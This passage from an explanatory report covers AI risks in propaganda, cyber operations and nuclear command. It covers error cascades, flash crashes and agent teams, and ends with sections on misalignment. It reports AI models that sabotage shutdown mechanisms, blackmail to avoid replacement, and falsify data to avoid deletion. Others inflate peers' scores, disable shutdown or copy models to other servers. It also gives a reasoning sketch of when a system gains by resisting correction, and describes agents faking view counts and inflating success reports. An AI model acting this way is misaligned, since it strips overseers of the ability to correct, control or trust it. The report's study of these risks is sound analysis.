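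Open political advertising is a separate matter because when a party signs its message, voters know whom to blame for any exaggeration and rivals can answer it. In safety tests before the November 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic treated ordinary campaign material as legitimate and fake personas as misuse. AI makes both more persuasive. Labeling a message as AI-written does little to protect readers, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not reduce persuasion. Voters probably learn more from the sponsor's name.

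### What an agent does with the wrong target

The persuasion researchers could ask people what they believed. An agent running a real campaign usually has to measure success by counting things such as replies or shares, which can rise even if the campaign is failing.

Suppose a campaign wants undecided voters in one province to oppose a military base. Out of 100,000 views, a calm argument draws 2,000 responses, 1,000 of them from these voters. A furious accusation draws 6,000 responses, but only 600 come from these voters and the rest come from people elsewhere who already agree. An agent that maximises responses will choose the accusation, which triples the total but gets 40% fewer responses from the undecided voters. If the agent then tests a slightly angrier version each day and keeps whichever version gets more responses, after a month of small changes the message may be one that no official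 would have approved.

In a close parallel from the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most change a person's mind, and had the persuader send that reply. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though nobody had asked for less accuracy. There is less evidence on engagement itself. Schroeder and colleagues forecast that people will steer groups of agents at first, and that the agents will later run millions of small tests on engagement data.

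An agent can also mislead its own side. The Malaysian platform let users set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. An agent told to reach a certain number of views could likewise fake them by having its accounts view one another's posts. Its commander would then read a report of great success, much as the operators of the Chinese spying campaign read Claude's inflated claims about stolen passwords.

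The campaign could also mislead the government running it. Because the campaign is secret, intelligence analysts in another department who follow the enemy's social media may not know that the accounts posing as soldiers' wives are fake. They could report the posts as evidence that enemy morale is collapsing, and their leaders might take a harder line as a result.

### A warning to soldiers that alarms their leaders

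Imagine that two states, A and B, have massed troops along their border, and A has no plan to attack. A's commander orders an AI agent to discourage B's soldiers. The agent's score is the number of posts in which the soldiers' relatives say they want them home.

1. The agent writes about bad food and late pay. Few people respond.
2. It tries a message saying that a certain brigade will be hit first and that its soldiers should leave before Friday. Frightened relatives share it widely.
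3. The agent writes hundreds of versions that name other brigades, in the voices of mothers, lorry drivers and villagers. It keeps the date, because versions with a date do better.
4. B's intelligence officers find many apparently unconnected people who expect an attack on Friday. Some soldiers have deserted, so the border is also weaker than it was.
5. B's leaders put their forces on alert and move missiles out of their bases. A's satellites detect this, and A's leaders, who have never heard of the Friday messages, conclude that B is about to strike.

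The agent's score rose throughout. The agent also didn't need a mass audience, because the readers who mattered were a few officers whose job is to look for such messages.

B's officers mistakenly counted one source many times. Suppose they initially put the chance of attack at 1% and think a local warning is three times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when one isn't. Five independent warnings would raise the chance to 71%. If all five have the same author, they count as one warning and raise the chance to only about 3%. If the officers knew that the author was an agent trying to get its posts shared, they could learn almost nothing about A's plans from the warnings. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about democracies, where a crowd's judgement is valuable only if its members judge independently.

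Human propagandists could make this mistake too, but one of them would have had to type "Friday" and might have asked whether a threat with a date was wise. A could keep that safeguard without much disruption by having a person approve each new theme and by barring dates, named units and any mention of nuclear weapons, because a campaign about morale can usually wait an hour for approval. The danger is greater if B's warning software reads social media directly (see the next section).

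### Taking it back

A could try to calm B by explaining what happened, but someone in A's government would first have to know. The commander approved a campaign about food and pay. An agent that held 10,000 conversations a day, with 37 checkable claims in each, would make 370,000 claims a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each claim would need more than 1,000 hours to read them. Software can search the records if somebody knows what to look for. A correction also has to reach the people who saw the original claim, including those who got it from a friend. Deleting the accounts would not reach them, and on the eve of a supposed attack it could look like an attempt to hide preparations.

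Even a true denial might fail, because a government planning an attack would also deny it. Fake official statements make this worse. In one campaign that Anthropic stopped, an Iranian operator wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guard spokesperson, and the network attributed false claims to American research institutes. OpenAI described Chinese operators who forged documents and posed as US officials. A direct line between governments avoids the forgeries, but it can't make an official's denial believable if he doesn't know what his own side's agent has been writing.

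The public loses a way of telling how many people hold a view. A citizen who sees a thousand angry posts cannot know whether they come from a thousand neighbours or one operator. A leader who wants to appear popular at home can exploit this as easily as a foreign enemy can. Exposing a campaign does not fully repair the damage. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust, and that people will accuse genuine users of being bots. A government that wants to know in a crisis whether its people would support a war or a retreat would have to ask them in a way that excludes fake accounts.

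## How a small error spreads within and between systems

A failing 46-cent chip sent American bomber crews to their aircraft in 1980, and an open internet connection let AI agents break into real companies in 2026. Small faults like these do great harm when a machine repeats an action often enough, when many machines share the fault, or when each error causes others. People have the least chance to stop a fault in a tightly coupled system, where the parts are linked so directly that a fault in one quickly reaches the next.

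### Repetition

If each action goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an average of one action in 1,000 goes wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 63% in 1,000 actions (1 − 0.999^1000) and over 99% in 5,000. A clerk who takes 20 actions a day needs 50 working days to reach 1,000. Claude made several requests per second at the peak of the Chinese spying campaign, so it could reach 1,000 actions in minutes.

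A developer would have to cut the error rate to about 1 in 100,000 actions to bring the chance of any error over 1,000 actions down to 1%. Most errors are harmless, so limiting what an agent can access may take less work than pursuing that accuracy.

### Copies that fail together

Engineers often protect a system by adding backups. If each copy fails once in 100 uses and the failures are independent, three copies all fail together only once in a million. But copies of one AI model share the same training, and often the same data. Let *s* be the chance of a fault that hits every copy at once, and *r* the chance that a copy otherwise fails by itself. Then:

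chance that all *n* copies fail = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*^*n*

The table assumes that each copy fails once in 100 uses. In the last column, a tenth of those failures come from a shared fault.

| Copies | All fail, if no faults are shared | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
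| 10 | practically never | about 1 in 1,000 |

Copies after the second add almost nothing. Nobody knows the right value of *s* for a military language model. Repeated runs of one model often give different answers, and a vote among them would remove some of the random errors but not the errors that training built into the model.

Copies can also interfere with one another even when each acts sensibly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. A shared record showed A working, so each agent had good reason to pick it. When all nine did, A completed six jobs and B completed none. If each agent had picked A with a probability of 81%, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

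### Chain reactions

Suppose each error causes an average of *R* further errors. If *R* is below 1, the chain dies out after an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) errors, counting the first, so *R* = 0.9 gives about 10. If *R* is 1.5, the tenth step adds about 58 errors, bringing the total to about 171. Growth stops only when someone intervenes or there is nothing left for the errors to affect. The Morris worm, for example, would have stopped spreading once it had infected every vulnerable machine.

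Even a mediocre check can stop a chain reaction. Catching 40% of the errors at every step reduces *R*, the average number of new errors each error causes, from 1.5 to 0.9. But the check has to work before the next step happens. People have time to meet and respond if each step takes a day, but ten one-second steps are over before anyone has read the first alert.

*R* also depends on how people respond. In Payne's nuclear games, a random accident could make a move up to three rungs more severe, and opponents treated these accidents as deliberate.

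### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. The parts are also tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before the operators can work out what is happening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while an indicator light suggested that it had closed. Perrow blamed the system rather than the operators, who thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

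Perrow also thought that no organisation could be well suited to running a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. People on the spot need to be free to improvise when parts interact in unforeseen ways, but tight coupling requires everyone to carry out central orders at once. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* adds the correction that complexity and coupling are only conditions for an accident, which some event still has to set off. A machine that repeats an action millions of times makes such an event much more likely.

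Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His research in formerly classified archives uncovered a number of close calls, including one during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. The alarm was a safety device, but because it linked the two bases, it allowed the guard's mistake to spread from one to the other.

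Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley took a more hopeful view. They studied organisations that run complex, tightly coupled technology with very few accidents. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* lists their examples as American air traffic control, flight operations on nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and a Californian power grid that included a nuclear plant. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) gives Sagan's summary of their recommendations: leaders should put safety first, several independent channels should carry communications and decisions, the people closest to a danger should have the authority to respond, and staff should train continually and learn from near misses.

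The absence of an accidental nuclear war fits both theories, since Sagan's close calls can be read as evidence of danger or of people coping with it. But nuclear command lacks the real experience that the Berkeley examples have. Air traffic controllers handle real aircraft on every shift and find out quickly when they make a mistake, whereas no officer has ever handled a real nuclear attack. AI agents in cyber operations could provide plenty of experience, but an organisation learns only from the mistakes it notices, and nobody found out that one of Anthropic's agents had broken into outside systems until seven months later.

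Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but reliable parts can still combine to cause an accident. Sagan's practical advice doesn't depend on who is right. In a later review essay, *On the Brink*, he argues that no nuclear policy requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. Taking weapons off high alert would loosen the coupling and give people longer to find a fault.

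### Machines reacting to machines in financial markets

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The official report, as quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, says that the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that this was dangerous because the program's sales raised the trading volume, which made it sell faster.

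Fast trading programs raised the volume further by reselling the contracts to one another. Suppose each contract sold led to 12 trades within a minute. The program would then sell another 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 contracts in the next minute, so *R* would be just above 1.

By 2:45:28, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, during which traders could still place or cancel orders. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and had nearly recovered by 3:08, although nobody had fixed the cause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, as prices rose.

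The pause covered only that contract. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' 2:40 prices. Analysts still dispute the seller's role. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the previous three days, which supports the point about reliable parts.

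An ordinary software fault caused a disaster at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reconstructed it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. That function no longer had a working counter to track when an order was complete.

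On 1 August 2012 the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on them too. Staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system.

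Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it left test data in a live trading system, much as NORAD had done in 1979, and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send out bad orders.

False information set off the third crash. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value, according to a Reuters estimate quoted by KQED. The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 that the report was false, the White House said the president was fine, and prices recovered. The message had never appeared on the agency's news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so a trading program that checked the wire before selling could have avoided the mistake. The media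 researcher Tero Karppi warns in Gambini's *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (2015) of unpredictable consequences when computers analyse what spreads on Twitter and act on it faster than people can respond.

### Does war have a trading halt?

| Event | Time until it stopped | What stopped it | Could a state in a crisis do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | 13 minutes | The exchange paused trading for everyone | No, because nobody can pause both sides |
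| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Knight stopped its own system from sending orders | Yes, if it knows that its own system is at fault |
| False tweet | 5 minutes until the denial | The supposed source and the White House denied the report | Only if the other side believes the denial |

The exchange could impose a pause because every trade in the contract went through it. A state that pauses its forces in a war has no guarantee that the enemy will pause too, and it may lose those forces if the enemy doesn't.

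Markets also recover because people can profit from correcting a mistake, for example by buying a share that has lost 60% of its price for no reason. A general who dismisses a threatening report gets no comparable reward if it is false and could lose an army if it is true. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did after the flash crash, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

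The nearest equivalent so far is a proposal in Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would be closer to the control that Knight lacked than to the exchange's pause, because each state would be restraining its own machines. This makes it easier to build, since no state would need an enemy's permission. But it would still have to cover every route to escalation. A firebreak around missile launches would not stop a cyber agent from disabling a satellite, just as the pause in one contract did not protect individual shares.

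### Teams of AI agents

Militaries are likely to use many agents at once, and two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that a group can do worse than a single agent.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the task if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance safety against cost.

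The teams' programs were cheaper but more dangerous. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the average share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so results from one task are a poor guide to how a model's teams will behave on another.

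Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after one module, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data or to fix harm when they found it. Three factors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents: whether any agent tested the program, found harm, and tried to fix it. The explanation held up less well on the news task.

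Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. Military organisations could easily copy this. However, the study covered only Claude models, and a safety lead that runs on the same model as the other agents could still miss the same problems they do.

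*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that serve different people and compete for a shared resource. It compared them with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

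Another setting was a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients, and the facts about a case were sometimes scattered over several calls. In those cases, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. For 80% of the patients whom the team failed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was often not the problem. Across the scenarios that both kinds of team ran, Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message each other succeeded more often (81%) than teams whose agents could (70%).

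Messages could also arrive too late. In tests where agents placed a group order or booking, one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A message about the request went to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but in a third to a half of those runs, depending on the model, the agent had not received it by the time it acted. When the failed Opus 5 runs were repeated with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they were repeated without the rule. The rule resembles a trading halt, and it worked because the software controlled the last step before the order became final.

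These were office tasks, and most of the failures were ordinary incompetence. They still matter for nuclear safety because a state's cyber command, intelligence agencies and missile forces also answer to different superiors and hold different facts. If each has its own AI agents, one agent may know that the state itself caused an alarming event while another is preparing the response.

### How cyber operations and false information reach nuclear forces

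A state that finds an intruder in its command network often can't tell a spy from a saboteur. If the network controls nuclear weapons, the state may fear that the intruder is preparing to disable them before a first strike.

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that conventional and nuclear forces increasingly depend on the same satellites and command systems. A satellite that detects nuclear missiles can also detect the conventional missiles used in a regional war. An enemy who disables the satellite to win that war also weakens the victim's nuclear warning, and the victim may think a nuclear attack is starting.

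AI may increase the number of states able to cause such a crisis. Su and colleagues warn that AI-enabled conventional weapons could give technologically limited states, including some without nuclear weapons, new ways to threaten a nuclear power's command system. The victim would then have more suspects and might blame its main rival for someone else's attack.

False data can also distort the warning. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that many experts, including former military officials, fear the "poisoning" of nuclear decision systems by false or corrupted data. Su and colleagues add that corrupted training data is especially dangerous in an opaque system because officers can't trace a strange conclusion to its cause.

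If an AI adviser reads news and social media, a forger can feed it a fake official statement by posting one in public, without breaking into any system. The adviser may then find the statement on ten sites and count one forgery as ten sources. AI agents can also make up false claims themselves. In the group-booking experiments, Paliskara and colleagues found an invented claim about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. An AI judge made that assessment and nobody checked it against human judgement, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even a much lower rate would matter if one agency's agent passed its inventions to another agency's agent.

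### A hypothetical chain from a wrong address to a nuclear alert

Imagine two nuclear-armed states, X and Y, in a tense dispute. Neither plans to attack.

| Step | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong address | X orders an AI agent to read the supply records of Y's army. One address on the list of permitted targets is out of date and now belongs to a satellite control station | The clerk who compiles the list, by checking that each address is current |
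| 2. Break-in | The agent enters the station and collects passwords in case it needs them. It reports that it has reached the supply network | The supervising officer, by reading the record of its actions as well as its summary |
| 3. Outage | The agent tries a password on a control computer, which restarts. For six minutes Y loses a satellite that carries both army messages and missile warnings | An operator in X, if the agent has to ask before it touches control equipment |
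| 4. Alarm | Y's security software finds the intruder and labels the event an attack on the warning system | Y's security analyst, by telling commanders that a spy could have caused the same outage |
| 5. Forgery | A prankster posts a fake statement in which X's defence ministry boasts of blinding Y. Three news sites copy it, and Y's AI adviser reports four confirmations | An intelligence officer, by checking the ministry's official channels |
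| 6. Dispersal | Y's leaders fear a first strike and move mobile missiles out of their bases | Y's president, by asking where the reports came from and whether the satellite is working again |
| 7. Nuclear alert | X's satellites detect the missiles. X's leaders know nothing about the break-in and put their own nuclear forces on alert | The head of X's cyber forces, by telling X's leaders what the agent did |

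Early in the chain, a clerk could prevent the crisis with a few minutes' work. By step 6, a president would have to doubt a report that seems to have four sources, and at step 7 the head of X's cyber forces would have to know about the mistake and admit it.

A detailed story like this can sound more likely than it is, because every step has to happen. If each step had a one-in-five chance of leading to the next, only one wrong address in 15,625 would end in a nuclear alert. But agents that made one error per 1,000 actions would make about 1,000 errors in a million actions. If all of those errors were as serious as the wrong address, which is a pessimistic assumption, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one led to a nuclear alert.

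Cutting the chance that each step leads to the next from one in five to one in ten would make the whole chain 64 times less likely, at one in a million. A crisis would raise the risk for X and Y, because everyone in the chain would be short of time and inclined to expect the worst. If that doubled the original one-in-five chance at every step, one wrong address in 244 would end in a nuclear alert.

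## Whether control can be taken back

In the imagined crisis between X and Y, someone at every step still had the knowledge and authority to prevent the next step. After years of delegating to AI, a state may no longer have such people, and its forces may struggle to carry out an order to switch the AI systems off.

### Removing one model from the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States partly tested whether control can be taken back from AI. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to bar the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products.

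Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), staff had used it to build automated routines for sifting data, and parts of the Maven targeting software relied on prompts and routines built with Claude Code. Some staff put off dropping Claude because they were still building more of these routines, while others went back to searching data by hand in Excel. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out that swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who relied on the old one takes much longer.

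The Pentagon removed Claude faster than the contractor expected. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). This was more than a month after the deadline, according to Qué! (*El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026). iNews24 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude (*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

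A determined military can therefore replace a deeply embedded supplier in about seven months. But the Pentagon gave most of the work to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and never tried to give it back to people. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon needed several. Having several protects it against losing a supplier but doesn't preserve its ability to work without AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

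### How a temporary arrangement becomes permanent

A military can return a task to people only if it has enough people who can do it. If 20 soldiers using the Maven software really do the work of 2,000, a corps that gave it up would have to find and train nearly 2,000 more soldiers or process far fewer targets.

People start to lose the skills for a task before AI has fully taken it over. Once they expect AI to do the task, employers stop training staff for it and workers stop learning it, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls "anticipatory disinvestment". Suppose an agency has 100 analysts, loses 15% of them each year and stops hiring because it expects software to replace them. After five years, 44 are left. If the agency then starts hiring again and a new analyst needs three years of training, it will be short of staff until year eight. By then, only 27 of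 the original analysts will remain to teach the new ones.

Other systems also come to depend on the machine. If a targeting program needs a list of objects every few seconds in a fixed format, a team of analysts can't simply take over from the software that supplied the list. Engineers would also have to rebuild the targeting program, and then whatever depends on it.

In quiet periods an AI system seems to work, so a commander who wants to spend money on keeping people trained to replace it has little evidence that they will be needed. In a crisis, when the system's faults matter most, switching it off would leave the state slower than its rival for months. An armed force could stay able to take back control by regularly switching the system off in exercises and measuring how well its staff cope, but it would have to start while enough of them still knew how to do the work without it.

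### The competition between states

Fear of a faster rival can also make states delegate in the first place. In the table, two states each choose whether to keep people in charge of a military task or delegate it to AI. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
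| **A delegates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps people in charge, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. A therefore delegates regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 2 although both would have had 3 if neither had delegated.

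Several changes would alter the result:

- **Worse accidents.** The scores already include the harm that each state expects from its own machines' errors. If leaders came to expect more than one extra point of harm, each state would do better to keep people in charge whatever the other did.
- **A smaller advantage.** If delegating alone earned 2.5 instead of 4, each state would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. With these numbers, it would have to be more than two-thirds sure. Weapons that can survive a surprise attack reduce the advantage of speed, so they help here.
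- **Repeated choices.** Suppose the states choose again every year, and each holds back until it sees the other delegate, then delegates for good. A state that delegates first gains one point that year and loses one in every later year. That isn't worth it if each year there is at least an even chance that the contest will go on for another. But this works only if each state can see what the other has done, and a commander may be able to delegate by changing a software setting.

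A treaty might also help, if the states could check it, which the next section examines.

The model fits some tasks much better than others. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that removing people from the decision to launch nuclear weapons would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. If he is right, delegating that decision lowers a state's score whatever its rival does, so there is no dilemma. The United States has known about Perimeter for decades and has not built a copy, which supports his view. For other tasks, he sees strong competitive pressure to automate. He says the advantages of automation make Pentagon officials uncomfortable about drawing any other firm lines around what humans must control.

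The table also treats each state as one player making one choice. In practice, many offices and contractors each delegate a little, often to save staff or time, with no rival in mind. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none of them knows the real scores. A state that wrongly believes its rival has delegated will respond as if the rival had.

### Systems that pursue the wrong aim

Most of the failures described so far were errors, such as a faulty chip or a wrong address. Misalignment is a different cause, and it may lead a system to resist correction. Engineers could simply replace the chip that raised the alarm in 1980. But a misaligned system would achieve less of its aim if its operators discovered the misalignment and retrained it. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to keep running, keep its access and avoid discovery.

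An AI system with almost any aim would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't pursue that aim once it was off. It wouldn't need to hate people or fear death. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final aims lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

An AI system's access to weapons and networks affects whether it could successfully resist correction. Suppose the system could expect to achieve a share *a* of its aim if it accepted correction, and that resisting would succeed with probability *q*. If success would let it achieve the whole aim and failure none of it, the system does better by resisting whenever *q* is greater than *a*. For example, let *a* be 10%. A chatbot without access to weapons or networks might have a 1% chance of success, so it would do better to accept correction.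 If the same model ran its operators' computer network and had a 30% chance, it would do better to resist. A model's good behaviour in a test where it has little access is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with much more.

The three fields in this report are dangerous together because people rely on all of them to correct a powerful system.

| If the system controls | People may lose |
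|---|---|
| Computer networks | Accurate records of what it did, commands that reach the machines it runs on, and a private way to discuss shutting it down |
| Public opinion | Agreement among officials and citizens that something is wrong |
| Weapons | Force as a last resort, for example to cut the power to a data centre |

A system that controlled nuclear weapons might deter people from shutting it down by threatening to use them, much as a state deters an attack. That threat would have limits as long as the system depended on people to run power stations and replace broken parts. Nobody has observed anything like this, and it would take planning over a much longer period than the 2026 break-ins did, in which agents were mostly trying to finish or cheat on the tests they had been given.

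### Whether current models resist correction

In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

A team at Google DeepMind repeated the test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, the team reports that Gemini was trying to finish its task and often mistook the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. When the team made clear in the instructions that accepting shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. The team concludes that this test offers no compelling evidence of a survival drive.

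Critics commenting below the report replied that a survival drive was never the main worry. They argued that the models acted to prevent shutdown because it would have interrupted their task, as the theory predicts. A clear instruction fixed one unwanted behaviour, they added, but nobody can list all the others in advance. A defender of the study answered that a model that gives up its task when told to is much safer than one that keeps pursuing an aim regardless of its instructions. Both points seem right, but they leave open which kind of model further training will produce.

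The discussion also quotes an Anthropic experiment in which the models' behaviour is harder to explain as trying to finish a task. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when a company planned to replace them, even though they had no assigned goal and the replacement was said to share their aims. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

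In 2026 researchers in California found that models also protected other models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes their tests of seven models in a fictional company, where doing the assigned work honestly would lead to another model's shutdown. Some models inflated the other model's scores, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model to another server. In trials where Gemini 3 Flash had previously worked well with the other model, it disabled the mechanism 99.7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the work, calling it unethical.

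The researchers' newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), concludes that models "can spontaneously develop their own goals". This claims more than the results show, since the lead researcher, Dawn Song, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models behave this way.

A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in five models but not its size. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different figures when it reran that model with the same set-up. In a further test, all four models were about as protective of a human colleague facing dismissal as of an AI, so loyalty to other machines is probably not the explanation. Whatever the motive, a commander who wants one AI to report another's faults could not rely on the report.

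Models schemed far less in tests that were closer to ordinary use. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Elstner reports almost no scheming by default across four realistic settings. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which falsified data in 3% of runs in one setting to avoid being deleted. Adding text that urged the model to pursue its goals raised this rate to 91%. Most text taken from real products had little effect, but a passage from one commercial browser raised the rate to 59%. Removing a single file-editing tool then cut it to 7%.

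*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks inside Google's research software, with opportunities to misbehave. The models did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged independence or gave them a hidden goal. *Gram* (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. They misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, often because they pursued the task too aggressively.

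These results make it unlikely that the tested models were secretly pursuing a stable plan of their own, because a stable plan would not depend on a file-editing tool. The results are less reassuring about military use, because an armed force would probably tell an agent to persist and to put its mission first, and similar text raised scheming in the tests. Developers have since released stronger models, and Apollo Research found that more capable models schemed more in its tests. Elstner adds that a sufficiently capable schemer would probably see that the opportunities in such tests were not worth the risk of getting caught.

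### Coups with obedient machines

A perfectly obedient system creates a different danger, because it also obeys someone who wants to seize power. Coups and repression have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

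Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82%. Real people influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a plot with fewer people has fewer chances to leak.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly deploy military AI that obeys only him. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that armed forces later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade. They propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest systems.

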